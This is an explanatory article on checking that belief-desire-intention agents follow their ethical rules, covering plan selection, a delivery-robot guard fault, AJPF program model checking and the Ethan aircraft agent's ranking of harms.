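# Checking that a BDI agent's code follows its specified ethical rules

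## What does it mean for an agent's code to follow its ethical rules?

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that chooses its actions by reasoning over an explicit store of beliefs, goals and plans. Researchers have tried using these agents to make decisions in spacecraft, unmanned aircraft and robots, often in place of a human pilot or operator. Some have explicit ethical rules, such as a ranking of harms, and must pick the least bad option when every option does some harm. A person or a tool can inspect both the rules and the program's code, so it makes sense to ask whether the program follows the rules in every situation it could encounter.

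### How a BDI agent chooses

The terms "belief", "desire" and "intention" have fairly modest technical meanings here. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) defines beliefs as the information an agent holds about itself, other agents and its surroundings. This information may be incomplete or wrong. Desires are the agent's long-term goals, and intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Desires may conflict with one another, but according to the survey *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), intentions may not. For example, a robot can desire both to deliver a parcel now and to recharge now, but it can adopt only one of these goals as an intention.

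An agent's know-how is stored in a library of plans, which a programmer usually writes in advance. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2026) describes three parts of a plan that recur across BDI languages. The trigger is the event that makes the plan worth considering, such as a new goal or a change in belief. The guard, which the paper also calls the "context", is the condition that must hold before the plan may start. The body is the sequence of actions and smaller goals to carry out.

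The agent then runs in a loop called the reasoning cycle. It reads its sensors and updates its beliefs. Each change of belief and each new goal produces an event. The agent takes one event and finds the plans whose triggers match it, called the relevant plans. It keeps the ones whose guards are true according to its current beliefs, called the applicable plans. If several remain, a selection function picks one, and the body of that plan becomes something the agent intends to carry out. Finally, the agent picks one of its intentions, executes the next action in it, and repeats the cycle.

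So in each cycle the agent picks an event, a plan and an intention. Bordini and colleagues let the user of the language define the functions that make these three choices, as in the older language AgentSpeak. For an agent with ethical rules, the choice of plan matters most, because the agent may be choosing between a harmful plan and a less harmful one.

A robot's BDI agent seldom controls the motors directly. A separate control system handles steering and balance, and a layer of software turns that system's measurements into statements the agent can reason with. For example, the control system may store exact coordinates, while the agent only holds the belief that the vehicle is close enough to where it should be. The agent makes its choices using a short list of such statements.

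With this design, the program's own data can explain why the robot took a certain corridor: it had a particular goal, its beliefs made a plan's guard true, and the selection function preferred that plan. Dennis and colleagues expect such explanations to help with certification and with accident reports, where an investigator wants to know what information the system had and what it was trying to do. Explanations matter more when ethics is involved, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*. People put up with a satnav that picks strange routes without giving a reason, but they are less likely to accept a machine that violates their privacy and can't explain why. Dennis and Fisher concede that the chain of logical steps can be hard to follow.

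### Implicit and explicit ethics

A machine can behave well without any ethics in its program. James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), gives the example of a cash machine, which must hand out the right amount of money, and of the devices that warn a pilot when the ground is near. Moor, a philosopher, calls these implicit ethical agents: their designers had safety or honesty in mind and built it in, and the machine itself processes nothing but account balances and altitudes. An explicit ethical agent has general principles of conduct among its data and applies them to the situation at hand, including situations where the principles conflict. In Moor's phrase it acts "from ethics, not merely according to ethics". (His other two kinds are machines whose actions merely have ethical consequences, and full ethical agents such as adult humans.)

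Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, accept Moor's scheme as a first indication but find it unclear both technically and philosophically, since Moor does not define "agent" and it can be disputed whether an autopilot is one. The distinction between implicit and explicit is still useful here because it shows a checker where to look. An explicit system contains its ethical rules as an object in the program, so the program's choices can be compared with them, whereas in an implicit system the ethics is in the designers' heads and documents.

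Dennis and Fisher (2024) argue in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* that explicit ethical agents are worth building because designers cannot work out in advance the ethics of every course of action a machine may face in changing, uncertain surroundings. The machine therefore has to make some ethical judgments while it runs. But it is not a full moral agent and does not choose its own standards of right and wrong, so in their view the people who develop or deploy it must make sure that its reasoning is ethical, which is why it needs checking.

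Most accounts credit Arkin and colleagues at Georgia Tech with the first working system of this sort, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. An ethical governor is a component that checks proposed actions against ethical rules before the machine executes them. Theirs compared any proposed use of lethal force with a list of prohibitions and obligations, and vetoed it if it broke one. If every option breaks a rule, however, the agent needs a ranking to choose among them.

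Dennis and Fisher define an ethical policy as a finite set of ethical concerns (their word is "principles"), each naming something the agent should neither cause nor allow, together with a total order on the set. Because the order is total, for any two concerns, either one is worse to violate or both are equally bad. The order on concerns is then used to rank plans. A plan that violates no concerns ranks above a plan that violates some, and when two plans each violate one concern, the plan with the less serious violation ranks higher. The highest-ranked plan is the least unethical one, even if it does some harm.

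### A delivery robot

A hypothetical robot carries parcels through an office building and can take one of two routes. On one, it has to block a fire exit with its trolley while it waits for a lift. The other runs through a narrow passage where the trolley scratches the wall. The owners consider blocking a fire exit worse than scratching a wall. For simplicity, the robot can't wait for a better moment.

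```
policy:  blocking a fire exit is worse than scratching a wall

plan A   (blocks the fire exit)
  trigger:  new goal: deliver the parcel
  guard:    believe the exit route is open
            and do not believe the wall route is open
  body:     take the exit route; hand over the parcel

plan B   (scratches the wall)
  trigger:  new goal: deliver the parcel
  guard:    believe the wall route is open
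  body:     take the wall route; hand over the parcel
```

The layout is roughly that of AgentSpeak, where a plan names a goal, then the guards, then the actions in sequence (*Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)*, 2025). As written, the program is correct. When both routes are open, the second line of plan A's guard rules that plan out, so only plan B applies. When only the exit route is open, plan A applies, and the robot blocks the exit because no better-ranked plan is available. The policy allows this because it ranks the plans but forbids neither.

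Now suppose the programmer forgets the second line of plan A's guard. When both routes are open, both plans apply, and the selection function chooses between them. If it takes the first applicable plan in the list, the robot chooses plan A and blocks the fire exit even though it could have used the other plan. The robot has broken its own ranking, although each plan looks sensible when read alone.

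This is realistic, because an old release of the BDI platform Jadex has such a default. According to Jadex's *Chapter 8. Plans*, all applicable plans start with the same priority, and the platform selects them in order of appearance. A programmer can switch to a random choice among plans of equal priority, but that would arguably make this fault harder to find, because the robot would block the exit on some runs and behave properly on others.

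| What the robot believes | Best plan under the policy | Full guard | Guard line missing, first plan wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both routes open | B | B | **A** |
| Only the exit route open | A | A | A |
| Only the wall route open | B | B | B |
| Neither route open | none | none | none |

The faulty program gives the right answer in three of the four rows. A tester who opened one route at a time would not find the fault.

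There is more than one way to mend it. The programmer can restore the missing line, or list plan B first. The second repair works, but it hides the ranking in the order of the file, and a colleague who later sorts the plans by name will undo it without noticing. In both of these versions the policy at the top might as well be a comment, because no part of the program reads it; in Moor's terms the robot is only implicitly ethical. To make it explicit, the programmer would record with each plan which concern it violates and write a selection function that looks the violations up in the policy:

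```
select(applicable plans):
  return a plan that the policy ranks best
```

This function makes the extra guard line on plan A unnecessary. The owners could also reverse the ranking or add a third concern without rewriting the guards. They would then depend on the function working as described in its one line, and in a real program it would be much longer.

### Verification and validation

A specification is a statement of what a system must do. For the delivery robot it consists of the policy plus the demand that the robot choose accordingly. To check a program against a specification with mathematical tools, somebody has to break the specification down into properties, meaning logical statements that every execution of the program must satisfy. One property of the robot, in words, is that it never takes the exit route while it believes the wall route is open. In the kind of notation that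 Dennis and colleagues use, this becomes

□ ¬( **B** wall_open ∧ **A** take_exit )

where □ means "at every moment", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", **B** marks something the agent believes and **A** marks the action it has just taken. (The formula assumes that the robot's beliefs about the two routes hold still during a delivery.) The faulty program violates this property in the first row of the table.

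Verification establishes that a system conforms to its specification, while validation establishes that the specification is what people wanted. Mistakes can occur in both the system and the specification. For ethical rules, Dennis and Fisher observed in 2018 that a programmer can implement the stated rules incorrectly, and that whoever states the rules can make mistakes in expressing the values behind them.

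Their 2024 paper divides the properties to be checked into two classes. Properties in the first class establish that the programmers have implemented the ethical reasoning mechanism correctly. Dennis and Fisher write that in many cases this means showing that the agent always chooses the least unethical action according to the theory it uses. Properties in the second class establish that the developers have identified the right ethical rules. For these, people decide what the correct action would be in a specific scenario, then check that the agent takes it. Dennis's 2023 slides, *Verifiable Machine Ethics*, also include a separate group of "sanity checks" for overriding safety concerns and legal constraints.

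Suppose someone enters the delivery robot's policy backwards, so that scratching a wall ranks as worse than blocking a fire exit. A selection function that correctly follows this policy will choose the route that blocks the fire exit over the one that scratches the wall. The robot will pass every check of the first class, because its choices match its policy. Only a scenario from the second class would expose the mistake, one in which both routes are open and a building manager has judged that the robot should scratch the wall. The same tool can test both kinds of property on the same program, but the expected answer comes from the policy in the first class and from a person's judgement of the situation in the second.

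Dennis and Fisher say that their classes correspond "in many ways" to verification and validation, and that qualification seems right. A scenario check covers only the scenarios someone thought of, so passing one leaves the rest of the policy open to doubt. The people concerned cannot remove that doubt by reading and approving the rules, as the same researchers learned from a smart-home agent that would not evacuate its residents in a fire. The first class is more tractable and is the main subject here.

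### The claim to test

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, summarise an earlier result of this first kind about autonomous vehicles. They had proved that the agent never executes a plan it knows to be unethical unless it has no ethical plan, in which case it chooses the least unethical one it has. *Formal Raising* (2026), an outside account, similarly describes the result as showing that an agent selects the most ethical plan available according to a specified policy.

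Several words in those summaries carry weight: "knows", "available", "specified". Spelled out, the claim is that for every input considered, the plan the agent chooses is one that the policy ranks best among the plans available to it, given the agent's beliefs. With *I* for the set of inputs under consideration, the same thing reads:

for every input *i* in *I*, and every plan *q* available given the beliefs that *i* produces, the policy ranks the chosen plan at least as high as *q*.

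"At least as high" allows for ties, so the agent may choose either of two equally bad plans. For the delivery robot, a plan counts as available when the robot believes the plan's route is open.

The reference to beliefs deliberately makes the claim much narrower. Dennis and colleagues argue that nobody can exhaustively verify an autonomous system together with its environment, because the real world is continuous and unpredictable. They therefore replace □ ¬bad, "nothing bad ever happens", with □ **B** ¬bad, "the agent always believes that nothing bad happens". This guarantee covers the system's decisions but not their effects. If a dirty sensor leads the delivery robot to believe that the wall route is closed, and it blocks the fire exit for that reason, the claim still holds because the robot chose the best plan it believed it had. The fault is in the sensor, not the robot's decision.

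The phrase "every input considered" serves a similar purpose. Dennis and colleagues work out from the agent's program which pieces of information can reach it, then try all combinations of them, including any that would never occur in the world. Dennis illustrates this with an agent that has two rules, to stop if it believes there is an obstacle and to follow a path if it believes there is one. One can check that, in all four combinations of obstacle and path, the agent tries to stop whenever it believes there is an obstacle, but this does not show that its brakes work.

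The delivery robot also needs only four combinations, so a small table could settle its case. Each further yes-or-no belief doubles the number, so ten beliefs give 1,024 combinations, not counting the different orders in which the information could arrive. Real rules also get complicated quickly. Dennis and Fisher cite what they call a fairly simple case study, in which a care robot has six possible actions and eight ethical features to weigh. Its rule for preferring one action over another divides the possible comparisons into 13 regions. Checking by hand is impractical at that size, so researchers use a model checker, a tool that explores every execution automatically. One reason to build a robot's decision-making as a BDI agent, according to *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), is that at least one BDI language has a model checker that examines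 the actual code the robot will run.

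## How does a model checker examine the agent's own program?

A model checker usually takes a description of everything a system can do and a property written in logic. It searches the description for a run that breaks the property, and prints that run if it finds one. If it completes the search without finding one, the property holds in every run. For BDI agents, researchers can have the model checker run the agent's program instead of giving it a description.

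### Searching for a run that breaks the property

Fisher and Dennis, in *Verifiable Autonomy*, a set of teaching slides, explain the search with a program that is only a few lines long:

```
x := a random choice of 1, 2, 3 or 4
while x is not 2:
    if x < 2 then x := x + 1
    if x > 2 then x := x - 1
```

A state is a snapshot of the program, which here is little more than the value of x. A run is a sequence of states. The random choice is a branching point, because the program can continue from it in four ways. If x starts at 4, the run goes 4, 3, 2 and stops. The other runs are shorter. Treating a stopped program as repeating its last state forever is convenient because it makes every run infinite.

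The property to check is that x will at some point be . In linear temporal logic, which is used to make statements about whole runs, this is ◇(x = 2), where ◇ means "now or at some later moment". The symbol □ means "at every moment", so the negation of ◇(x = 2) is □(x ≠ 2), which means that x is never 2. People often combine the two symbols, as in □(request ⇒ ◇answer), which means that an answer eventually follows every request.

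The model checker turns the negated property, □(x ≠ 2), into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run one state at a time and accepts only runs that break the original property. Because runs are infinite, the tool uses a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if reading it takes the automaton through a marked state infinitely often. A single marked state is enough for this property. The automaton stays in that state while x is not 2. If x becomes 2, the automaton has no move left and rejects the run.

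The last step is to check whether the program has any run that the automaton accepts. The tool could combine the program and automaton into one larger automaton, called their product, and examine that, but the product can be enormous. Many tools therefore work "on the fly". They advance the program and the automaton together, one step at a time, and abandon a run once the automaton has rejected it. In the example, all four runs reach 2 and the automaton rejects them all, so the property holds.

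If we delete the last line of the program, a run that starts at 3 goes round the loop without changing anything. The model checker returns to a state it has already visited, with the automaton in its marked state throughout the loop, and reports a counterexample in which x starts at 3 and stays there forever. A finite search can settle a question about infinite runs because a program with finitely many states must eventually repeat a state if it never stops. For a property of the form □¬bad, the counterexample is simpler, since a path to one bad state is enough.

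### Running the program itself

In ordinary model checking, someone has to write a model of the program, and the result applies to the program only as far as the model resembles it. Early checks of BDI agents had this difficulty because researchers translated AgentSpeak programs into the input language of an existing model checker. Each further agent language would have needed its own translation. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Model checking agent programming languages*, call this translation work tedious and error-prone, and they built a system to avoid it.

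Their system relies on program model checking, in which the tool executes the program in every way it can run. Java PathFinder, a tool from NASA's Ames Research Center, does this for Java programs. A Java program normally runs on a virtual machine, which is software that carries out the program's compiled instructions. Java PathFinder substitutes its own virtual machine, which records the program's state (the contents of memory and the point each thread of execution has reached) during the run. When a run ends or reaches a state already recorded, the machine restores the state at the most recent branching point with an untried option and takes that option.

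Branching comes from the different orders in which Java threads can take turns and from the program's random choices. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013), in *Verifying autonomous systems*, explain that the checker explores both outcomes of a random choice. A "listener", a piece of code that watches the virtual machine, moves the automaton for the negated property forward as the state changes.

A BDI agent's plans are not Java code, so Java PathFinder cannot run them directly. It can run a Java program that reads the plans and carries them out, which is to say an interpreter. The full arrangement has four layers:

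```
agent program     beliefs, goals and plans, for example in Gwendolen
interpreter       Java code that performs the reasoning cycle,
                  built with the Agent Infrastructure Layer
AJPF              runs the agent a cycle at a time, checks the property
Java PathFinder   explores every branch and backtracks
```

The Agent Infrastructure Layer (AIL) is a toolkit of Java classes for building such interpreters. It supplies what BDI languages have in common, such as a belief base, a plan library, intentions and the usual rules for moving through a reasoning cycle. Developers adapt these to the language they are implementing. Dennis and colleagues took about two weeks to do this for the language GOAL and about a week for SAAPL. Gwendolen, the BDI language used in most of the examples below, began as a by-product of the toolkit's design.

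AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) connects the interpreter to the model checker. Its controller runs the agent for one step of reasoning, normally a whole cycle, and then tests the property. Testing more often would slow the search, because each test can add branches to it. But testing only once per cycle misses any condition that arises and disappears within a cycle.

Researchers who say AJPF checks an agent's actual code mean that it checks the plans as the programmer wrote them, along with the interpreter that runs them. Nobody translates the plans into a diagram or another notation first, which removes one common source of error. The result still depends on the interpreter, and Dennis and colleagues did not verify the interpreters they built.

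### What a property can mention

An ordinary temporal formula refers to variables such as x. For an agent, what matters is what it believes and what it is trying to do, so AJPF's property language adds five operators. In the table, *ag* is the name of an agent and *f* is a simple fact without variables, such as "the wall route is open".

| Operator | When it is true |
|---|---|
| **B**(*ag*, *f*) | *f* follows from the agent's beliefs, by the inference rules of its own language |
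| **G**(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's goals |
| **I**(*ag*, *f*) | *f* is one of the agent's goals and the agent has selected a plan for it |
| **A**(*ag*, *f*) | the last action that changed the environment was *f*, and this agent took it |
| **P**(*f*) | *f* is true in the environment and open to perception (a "percept") |

Dennis and colleagues let the user write each of these as a formula by itself, or build longer formulas from shorter ones with ¬, ∨ ("or") and two temporal operators, U and R. For any formulas φ and ψ, φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") means that ψ becomes true at some point and φ holds until then. The formula φ R ψ ("φ releases ψ") means that ψ holds up to and including the moment φ becomes true, or forever if φ never does. The other symbols are abbreviations, with ◇φ short for "true U φ" and □φ short for "false R φ".

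The delivery robot from the previous section shows how goals and intentions differ. If both of its routes are closed, it still has the goal of delivering the parcel, so **G** is true, but no plan applies, so **I** is false. Not believing something also differs from believing the opposite. The formula ¬**B**(robot, wall_open) is true if the robot believes that the wall route is closed, but also if it has no information about the route.

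The language is deliberately small. Its operators cannot be nested, so it cannot express one agent's beliefs about another agent's beliefs. A statement about every square of the grid has to list the squares individually. The language also cannot express probabilities or deadlines. Fisher and Dennis give an example of what they could not yet fully verify: if I am more than 75% sure that the shop assistant will at some point want to sell me shoes, then I intend to leave within five seconds. They add that many real requirements are logically very simple. The ranking of harms in an ethical policy seems to be one of them, since it needs no deadlines or beliefs about beliefs.

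### An environment that returns every input

The small program with x takes no input from outside, but a robot's agent also reads sensors. To explore all the agent's runs, Java PathFinder needs Java code that stands in for the outside world.

Dennis and colleagues try every combination of inputs that can reach the agent, using a stand-in for the world that models almost nothing of it. The person doing the verification lists the possible percepts and messages, then writes this stand-in, called a verification environment, which returns a random selection from the list whenever the agent consults its sensors. Java PathFinder follows every outcome of a random choice, so the agent receives every combination.

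One of their examples is a robot that searches a collapsed building for survivors, with the building reduced to a grid of nine squares. The only percept that matters is whether the robot can see a human in its present square. With no environment at all the robot would never see anyone, and the check would cover only half of its program. With the random one, AJPF verified this property, here as Fisher and Dennis type it in their slides:

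```
[] (B(searcher, leave)
    -> (B(searcher, found) || B(searcher, area_empty)))
```

In words, whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found someone or that the area is empty.

The stand-in over-approximates the real world, because it can produce every sequence of inputs that the real world can, and many that the real world never will. If a property of the agent's beliefs and choices holds for all of these sequences, it also holds for whatever inputs the agent receives in use. This is true even if the sensors are inaccurate, because the check already includes wrong readings. However, the list of inputs must be complete, and the stand-in must let them change whenever the real ones can. If the verifier forgets a message from a second robot, or lets a reading change only once when the real one flickers, the check will miss some possible runs.

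Claims about what happens outside the agent need further assumptions. To show that the search robot finds the human, Dennis and colleagues assumed that its sensors are correct, that it is always in the square where it believes it is, and that the human stays still. They wrote each assumption as a formula and combined these with a property AJPF had already verified: a robot that never sees a human eventually believes it has visited every square. An automatic logic prover could then derive that the robot finds the human. Without the assumption that the human stays still, the proof fails, because a human who moves may never be in the same square as the robot. In a detailed simulation, the same assumption might go unnoticed in the simulator's code, and part of the purpose of the method is to make such assumptions explicit.

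An environment this permissive can produce false alarms, in which the agent misbehaves only on a combination of inputs that could never occur. It also makes "eventually" properties hard to verify. Dennis and colleagues describe a second robot that lifts rubble until its sensors report that the trapped person is clear. AJPF explores a run in which the sensors never report this, so it cannot verify that the robot will eventually believe the person is free. The researchers instead verified that, once the robot believes there is a human at some position, it eventually either intends to free them or believes it has done so. They could reach the stronger conclusion by assuming that rubble does get cleared if the robot keeps lifting it.

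Some rules concern the physical world. Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, checked an agent for an unmanned aircraft against 23 properties drawn from the British Rules of the Air and from interviews about good airmanship. One rule requires aircraft approaching head-on to turn right. The corresponding property is that if the agent believes there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes it has entered its "emergency avoid" phase. The formula leaves out the right turn because a separate route planner works it out, and Webster and colleagues assume that the planner does so correctly. They use the same formula for two other rules about collisions. For a rule that sets a minimum distance of 500 feet, they also built a more explicit model of the airspace that included distances and times,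 and verified that the aircraft keeps that distance from an intruder. This result gives more information about how the aircraft flies, but it is only as reliable as the model of the airspace.

The method finds faults that matter even when the environment is crude. Dennis and colleagues applied it to the agent of a satellite whose software the developers had already built and tested. Fisher, Dennis and Webster report that they could not verify that the satellite would always return to its path under suitable conditions. If a message told the satellite to go to a new position while it was recovering from a broken fuel line, it could try to move to two places at once. To find this fault by testing, a tester would have had to think of sending that message at that moment. When Webster and colleagues checked the aircraft's agent, AJPF found one property to be false. They traced the error, corrected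 the agent and ran the check again.

### The delivery robot under the checker

The delivery robot is small enough to follow through the whole procedure. Its owners rank blocking a fire exit as worse than scratching a wall. In a notation close to Gwendolen's, where `+!` marks a new goal and the guard stands in braces, the faulty version of its program looks like this:

```
+!delivered : { B exit_open } <- take_exit, hand_over, +delivered;
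+!delivered : { B wall_open } <- take_wall, hand_over, +delivered;
```

The guard in the first line should also contain `~B wall_open`, which means the robot does not believe the wall route is open. The final `+delivered` adds the belief that the parcel has arrived, so the interpreter registers the robot's goal as achieved.

The robot has two inputs, one for each route. The verification environment draws each of them at random at the start of a delivery and then leaves it alone. The property from the previous section, with the agent's name filled in, is

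□ ¬( **B**(robot, wall_open) ∧ **A**(robot, take_exit) )

and its negation is ◇( **B**(robot, wall_open) ∧ **A**(robot, take_exit) ). The automaton for the negation waits until it reads a state in which the robot believes the wall route is open and has just taken the exit route. From then on it accepts, whatever comes next.

Suppose that the checker always tries "closed" before "open", and draws the exit route first. The search then goes as follows.

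1. Both routes are closed. No plan applies, the robot takes neither route, and the automaton is still waiting when the run has nothing new to show. The checker backtracks to the latest choice, which is the wall route.
2. The exit route is closed and the wall route is open. Only the second plan applies, and the robot scratches the wall. The checker has now used up the options for the wall route, so it goes back to the choice for the exit route.
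3. The exit route is open and the wall route is closed. The robot blocks the fire exit, but it doesn't believe that the wall route is open, so the property holds.
4. Both routes are open. Both plans apply. The AIL's default selection function takes the first plan in the list, the robot executes `take_exit`, and at the end of that reasoning cycle the automaton finds the state it was waiting for.

AJPF stops and reports the fourth run as a counterexample. It shows the programmer that both routes were open, both plans were applicable, and the interpreter chose the wrong one. After the programmer restores the missing part of the guard, only the second plan applies in the fourth run. All four runs now satisfy the property, and AJPF reports success.

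Listing the wall plan first would also make the check pass, because the checker does not distinguish robust repairs from fragile ones. But if somebody later changes the order, rerunning the check will produce the counterexample again. AJPF would also find the fault if the agent chose randomly between applicable plans, because it treats that choice as one more branch.

The property depends on the environment not changing the two inputs. The operator **A** refers to the robot's last action, however long ago the robot took it. If the wall route opened while the robot was waiting for the lift, `take_exit` would still be its last action, and AJPF would report a violation even though the robot had chosen correctly given its beliefs at the time. Fixing the inputs for the length of a delivery prevents this false alarm, but the check then does not cover what the robot does when a route opens or closes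 partway through.

### What the search costs

Four runs are quick to check, but the number grows rapidly. If both of the robot's readings could change in each of three reasoning cycles, there would be 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 sequences of inputs instead of four. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* gives a more realistic figure. Dennis, Fisher and Winfield wrote a verification environment for a component that compares actions by their predicted results. It had four actions and four possible bad outcomes, each of which could be present or absent for each action, making 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations for a single decision. When agents run side by side, the checker must also cover the different orders in which they can take their turns. Researchers call this exponential growth state explosion.

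The number of states must also be finite, which is another reason to give an agent yes-or-no beliefs, such as that the separation from another aircraft is safe, instead of exact distances and speeds. The original robot experiment took place on a real floor, where a robot can be in infinitely many positions, so Dennis, Fisher and Winfield had to put their robot on a five-by-five grid.

Program model checking is slow even compared with other model checking. An interpreter executes every step of the agent. That interpreter runs on Java PathFinder's virtual machine, which is itself a Java program running on an ordinary virtual machine. Fisher and Dennis write that AJPF takes minutes or hours, while tools such as SPIN and NuSMV, which check separately written models, take seconds. Webster and colleagues mention "hours, minutes or even days" for program checkers in general. These are general remarks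 from the 2010s rather than measurements of the same program on the same computer, so they give only an order of magnitude.

In their 2011 system, Dennis and colleagues shortened the search by marking stretches of interpreter code as atomic, so that the checker treats each as one step and never backtracks into the middle of it. They also set the checker to ignore data such as counters when it compares states. A counter that goes up in every cycle would make each state look new, and the checker would never detect a return to an earlier one. The agent's design can also reduce the number of states, which is partly why Webster and colleagues had theirs consult the aircraft's subsystems one at a time.

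One can also use AJPF only to build the model, then check it with a faster tool. Dennis, Fisher and Webster (2013), in *Using Agent JPF to Build Models for Other Model Checkers*, extended AJPF to export a model of the agent program to SPIN or to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They argue that this makes checking more efficient and gives access to richer property languages. AJPF still has to run the agent program to produce the model, so the gain is probably largest when checking many properties of the same program.

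PRISM can calculate properties that AJPF's own language cannot express, such as the probability of an event. In the grid experiment, a robot tried to keep two simulated humans out of a hole, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards it at every step. AJPF could establish whether a human could ever fall in. PRISM used the exported model to calculate that one of them never does and that the other does with probability 0.71875. These figures are exact for the grid model, but Dennis, Fisher and Winfield warn that such figures differ greatly from those of the original experiment with physical robots, mainly because the grid is so much cruder.

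AJPF is still in use. *Safe-ROS* (2025), an architecture for robots in safety-critical settings, has a BDI agent as the robot's safety function, and its developers use AJPF to check that agent against formal safety requirements. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (October 2022) had proposed a similar role for AJPF in robots that inspect nuclear waste stores. It reports no new check, but it mentions that slow verification can be tolerable because AJPF runs before the robot is in operation, so even a search that takes hours does not slow the robot's decisions.

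## Does an aircraft agent choose the least unethical plan?

The delivery robot has only two concerns to rank, and a careful reader could find its fault without any tool. An unmanned aircraft in an emergency has more concerns to weigh. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a BDI agent for such emergencies in a language they called Ethan, and used AJPF to check how it chooses. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) developed the theory and the checks further.

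Their motive was certification. A regulator who licenses a manned aircraft relies on the pilot to act in many ways that no document requires. For example, the pilot won't use the aircraft to commit murder, and will break the Rules of the Air if necessary to save a life. An unmanned aircraft has no pilot to supply this judgement, so somebody has to write it down as a requirement, and the regulator will want evidence that the software meets it.

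Dennis and colleagues assume that the aircraft's everyday plans are ethical and have already been verified against the Rules of the Air. Ethan's ethical reasoning starts when no plan applies, or when the agent has tried a plan and it doesn't seem to be working.

### General concerns and particular ones

The 2013 paper begins with four general concerns: do not harm people, do not harm animals, do not damage yourself, and do not damage property. Harming people is the worst violation and damaging property is the mildest. These concerns are abstract (the paper's word is "formal"). They apply anywhere but don't specify what would violate them in the agent's current situation. For example, moving ten metres to the left might endanger people when the aircraft is on the ground but be harmless when it is in the air.

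The agent therefore works with context-specific concerns, which the paper calls "substantive". Each has the form

E(*c*, φ, *i*)

where *c* is a context, φ is a concrete outcome that would violate some abstract concern in that context, and *i* is a rank. Rank 1 is the mildest, and higher numbers are worse. In Ethan every phase of flight, such as taxiing or landing, is one context. The ethical policy for that phase is its list of ranked concerns.

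In the 2016 definitions, which Dennis and Fisher restate in a 2024 paper, every policy also contains a dummy concern. Nothing can violate it, and it is ranked milder than all the others, so any real violation counts as strictly worse than none.

Dennis and colleagues treat all these concerns as soft constraints, which the agent may violate when it has no better option. Unlike Arkin's ethical governor, which vetoes forbidden actions, Ethan's counterpart is part of the agent, acts before the agent has picked a plan, and forbids nothing outright. Ethan's concerns are all in force at once, whereas what philosophers call a contrary-to-duty rule comes into force only after someone has broken another rule (you shouldn't damage your neighbour's fence, but if you do, you should pay for it).

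The scheme makes some large simplifications. The agent registers whether a plan violates a concern but not how badly, so a plan that might bruise one person and a plan that might kill ten each count as one violation of "do not harm people". The designers must also know every context in advance, and the aircraft can be in only one at a time. If two contexts overlapped, the policy could have gaps. For example, if one context ranks φ₂ as worse than φ₁ and the other ranks φ₃ as worse than φ₁, the agent has no ranking between φ₂ and φ₃. Dennis and colleagues leave this problem to later work, along with the harder problem of an aircraft entering a context that nobody has described to it.

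### Comparing two plans

A policy ranks concerns, but the agent has to choose between plans, and a plan can violate several concerns at once. The 2013 paper defines an order over plans for this purpose. Its first clause contains what must be a misprint, since it asks for a concern in one set that outranks every concern in the same set, and no concern outranks itself. With that corrected, the definition is as follows. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be plans, and let S₁ and S₂ be the sets of concerns they violate. Then *p*₁ is more ethical than *p*₂ when either of these holds:

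1. S₂ contains a concern that ranks higher (is worse) than every concern in S₁.
2. For some rank *i*, S₁ contains fewer concerns of rank *i* than S₂ does, and each concern in S₁ that ranks above *i* pairs off with one in S₂ of the same rank.

If neither plan is more ethical than the other, they are equally ethical.

The order puts the plan with fewer violations at the worst rank first. If two plans tie there, it compares them at the next rank down, and so on. Read this way, the second clause covers every case that the first one does, because a plan with no violations at a given rank has fewer than a plan with any. The misprint therefore matters little, provided that the reader takes it literally and ignores the first clause.

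Dennis restates the order in three clauses in her 2023 slides on the 2016 article. A plan that violates some concern is worse than a plan that violates none. Otherwise, the comparison excludes the concerns that both plans violate, and the worse plan is the one whose worst remaining violation is more serious. If those violations are equally serious, the plan that violates more concerns is worse. This supports the correction, which also compares one plan's concerns with the other's.

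The two versions can disagree only when some concerns share a rank. Suppose that hitting a person and hitting a manned aircraft both have rank 3. Plan X risks hitting a person and violates one concern of rank 2. Plan Y risks hitting a manned aircraft and violates two concerns of rank 1. Under the 2013 definition, the plans tie at rank 3, and Y is less unethical because it has no violations at rank 2. Under the slides' version, the plans tie on their worst concerns, and X is less unethical because it has two violations and Y has three. The slides' version may just be an abbreviation, and the difference affects neither of the examples below. But anyone who wants to prove that an agent picks the least unethical plan has to choose one definition first.

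Both versions imply that no number of lesser harms outweighs a greater one. The agent prefers a plan that violates every concern of ranks 1 to 3 to a plan that violates a single concern of rank 4. The number of violations matters only between concerns of equal rank, where the result depends on how finely the designers have divided them. If they split "do not collide with airport hardware" into runway lights and signs, a plan that hits both counts as two violations instead of one. In 2018 Dennis and Fisher mentioned a related worry about Ethan, which treats colliding with people and colliding with aircraft as separate matters although both are about safety. They said that researchers lacked a good account of what should count as a single ethical feature.

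### What Ethan adds to Gwendolen

In an emergency nobody foresaw, an agent's plan library may have nothing suitable, so Dennis and colleagues extended Gwendolen in four ways:

- The agent stores its ethical concerns, each with a rank and a guard that states the context in which it applies.
- It keeps a record of the plans it has tried for each goal, and doesn't try the same plan twice for the same goal.
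- When it has no plans left for a goal, it asks an external planner for new ones. The planner labels each new plan with the concerns that the plan risks violating.
- When several plans apply, it selects the most ethical one according to the plan order.

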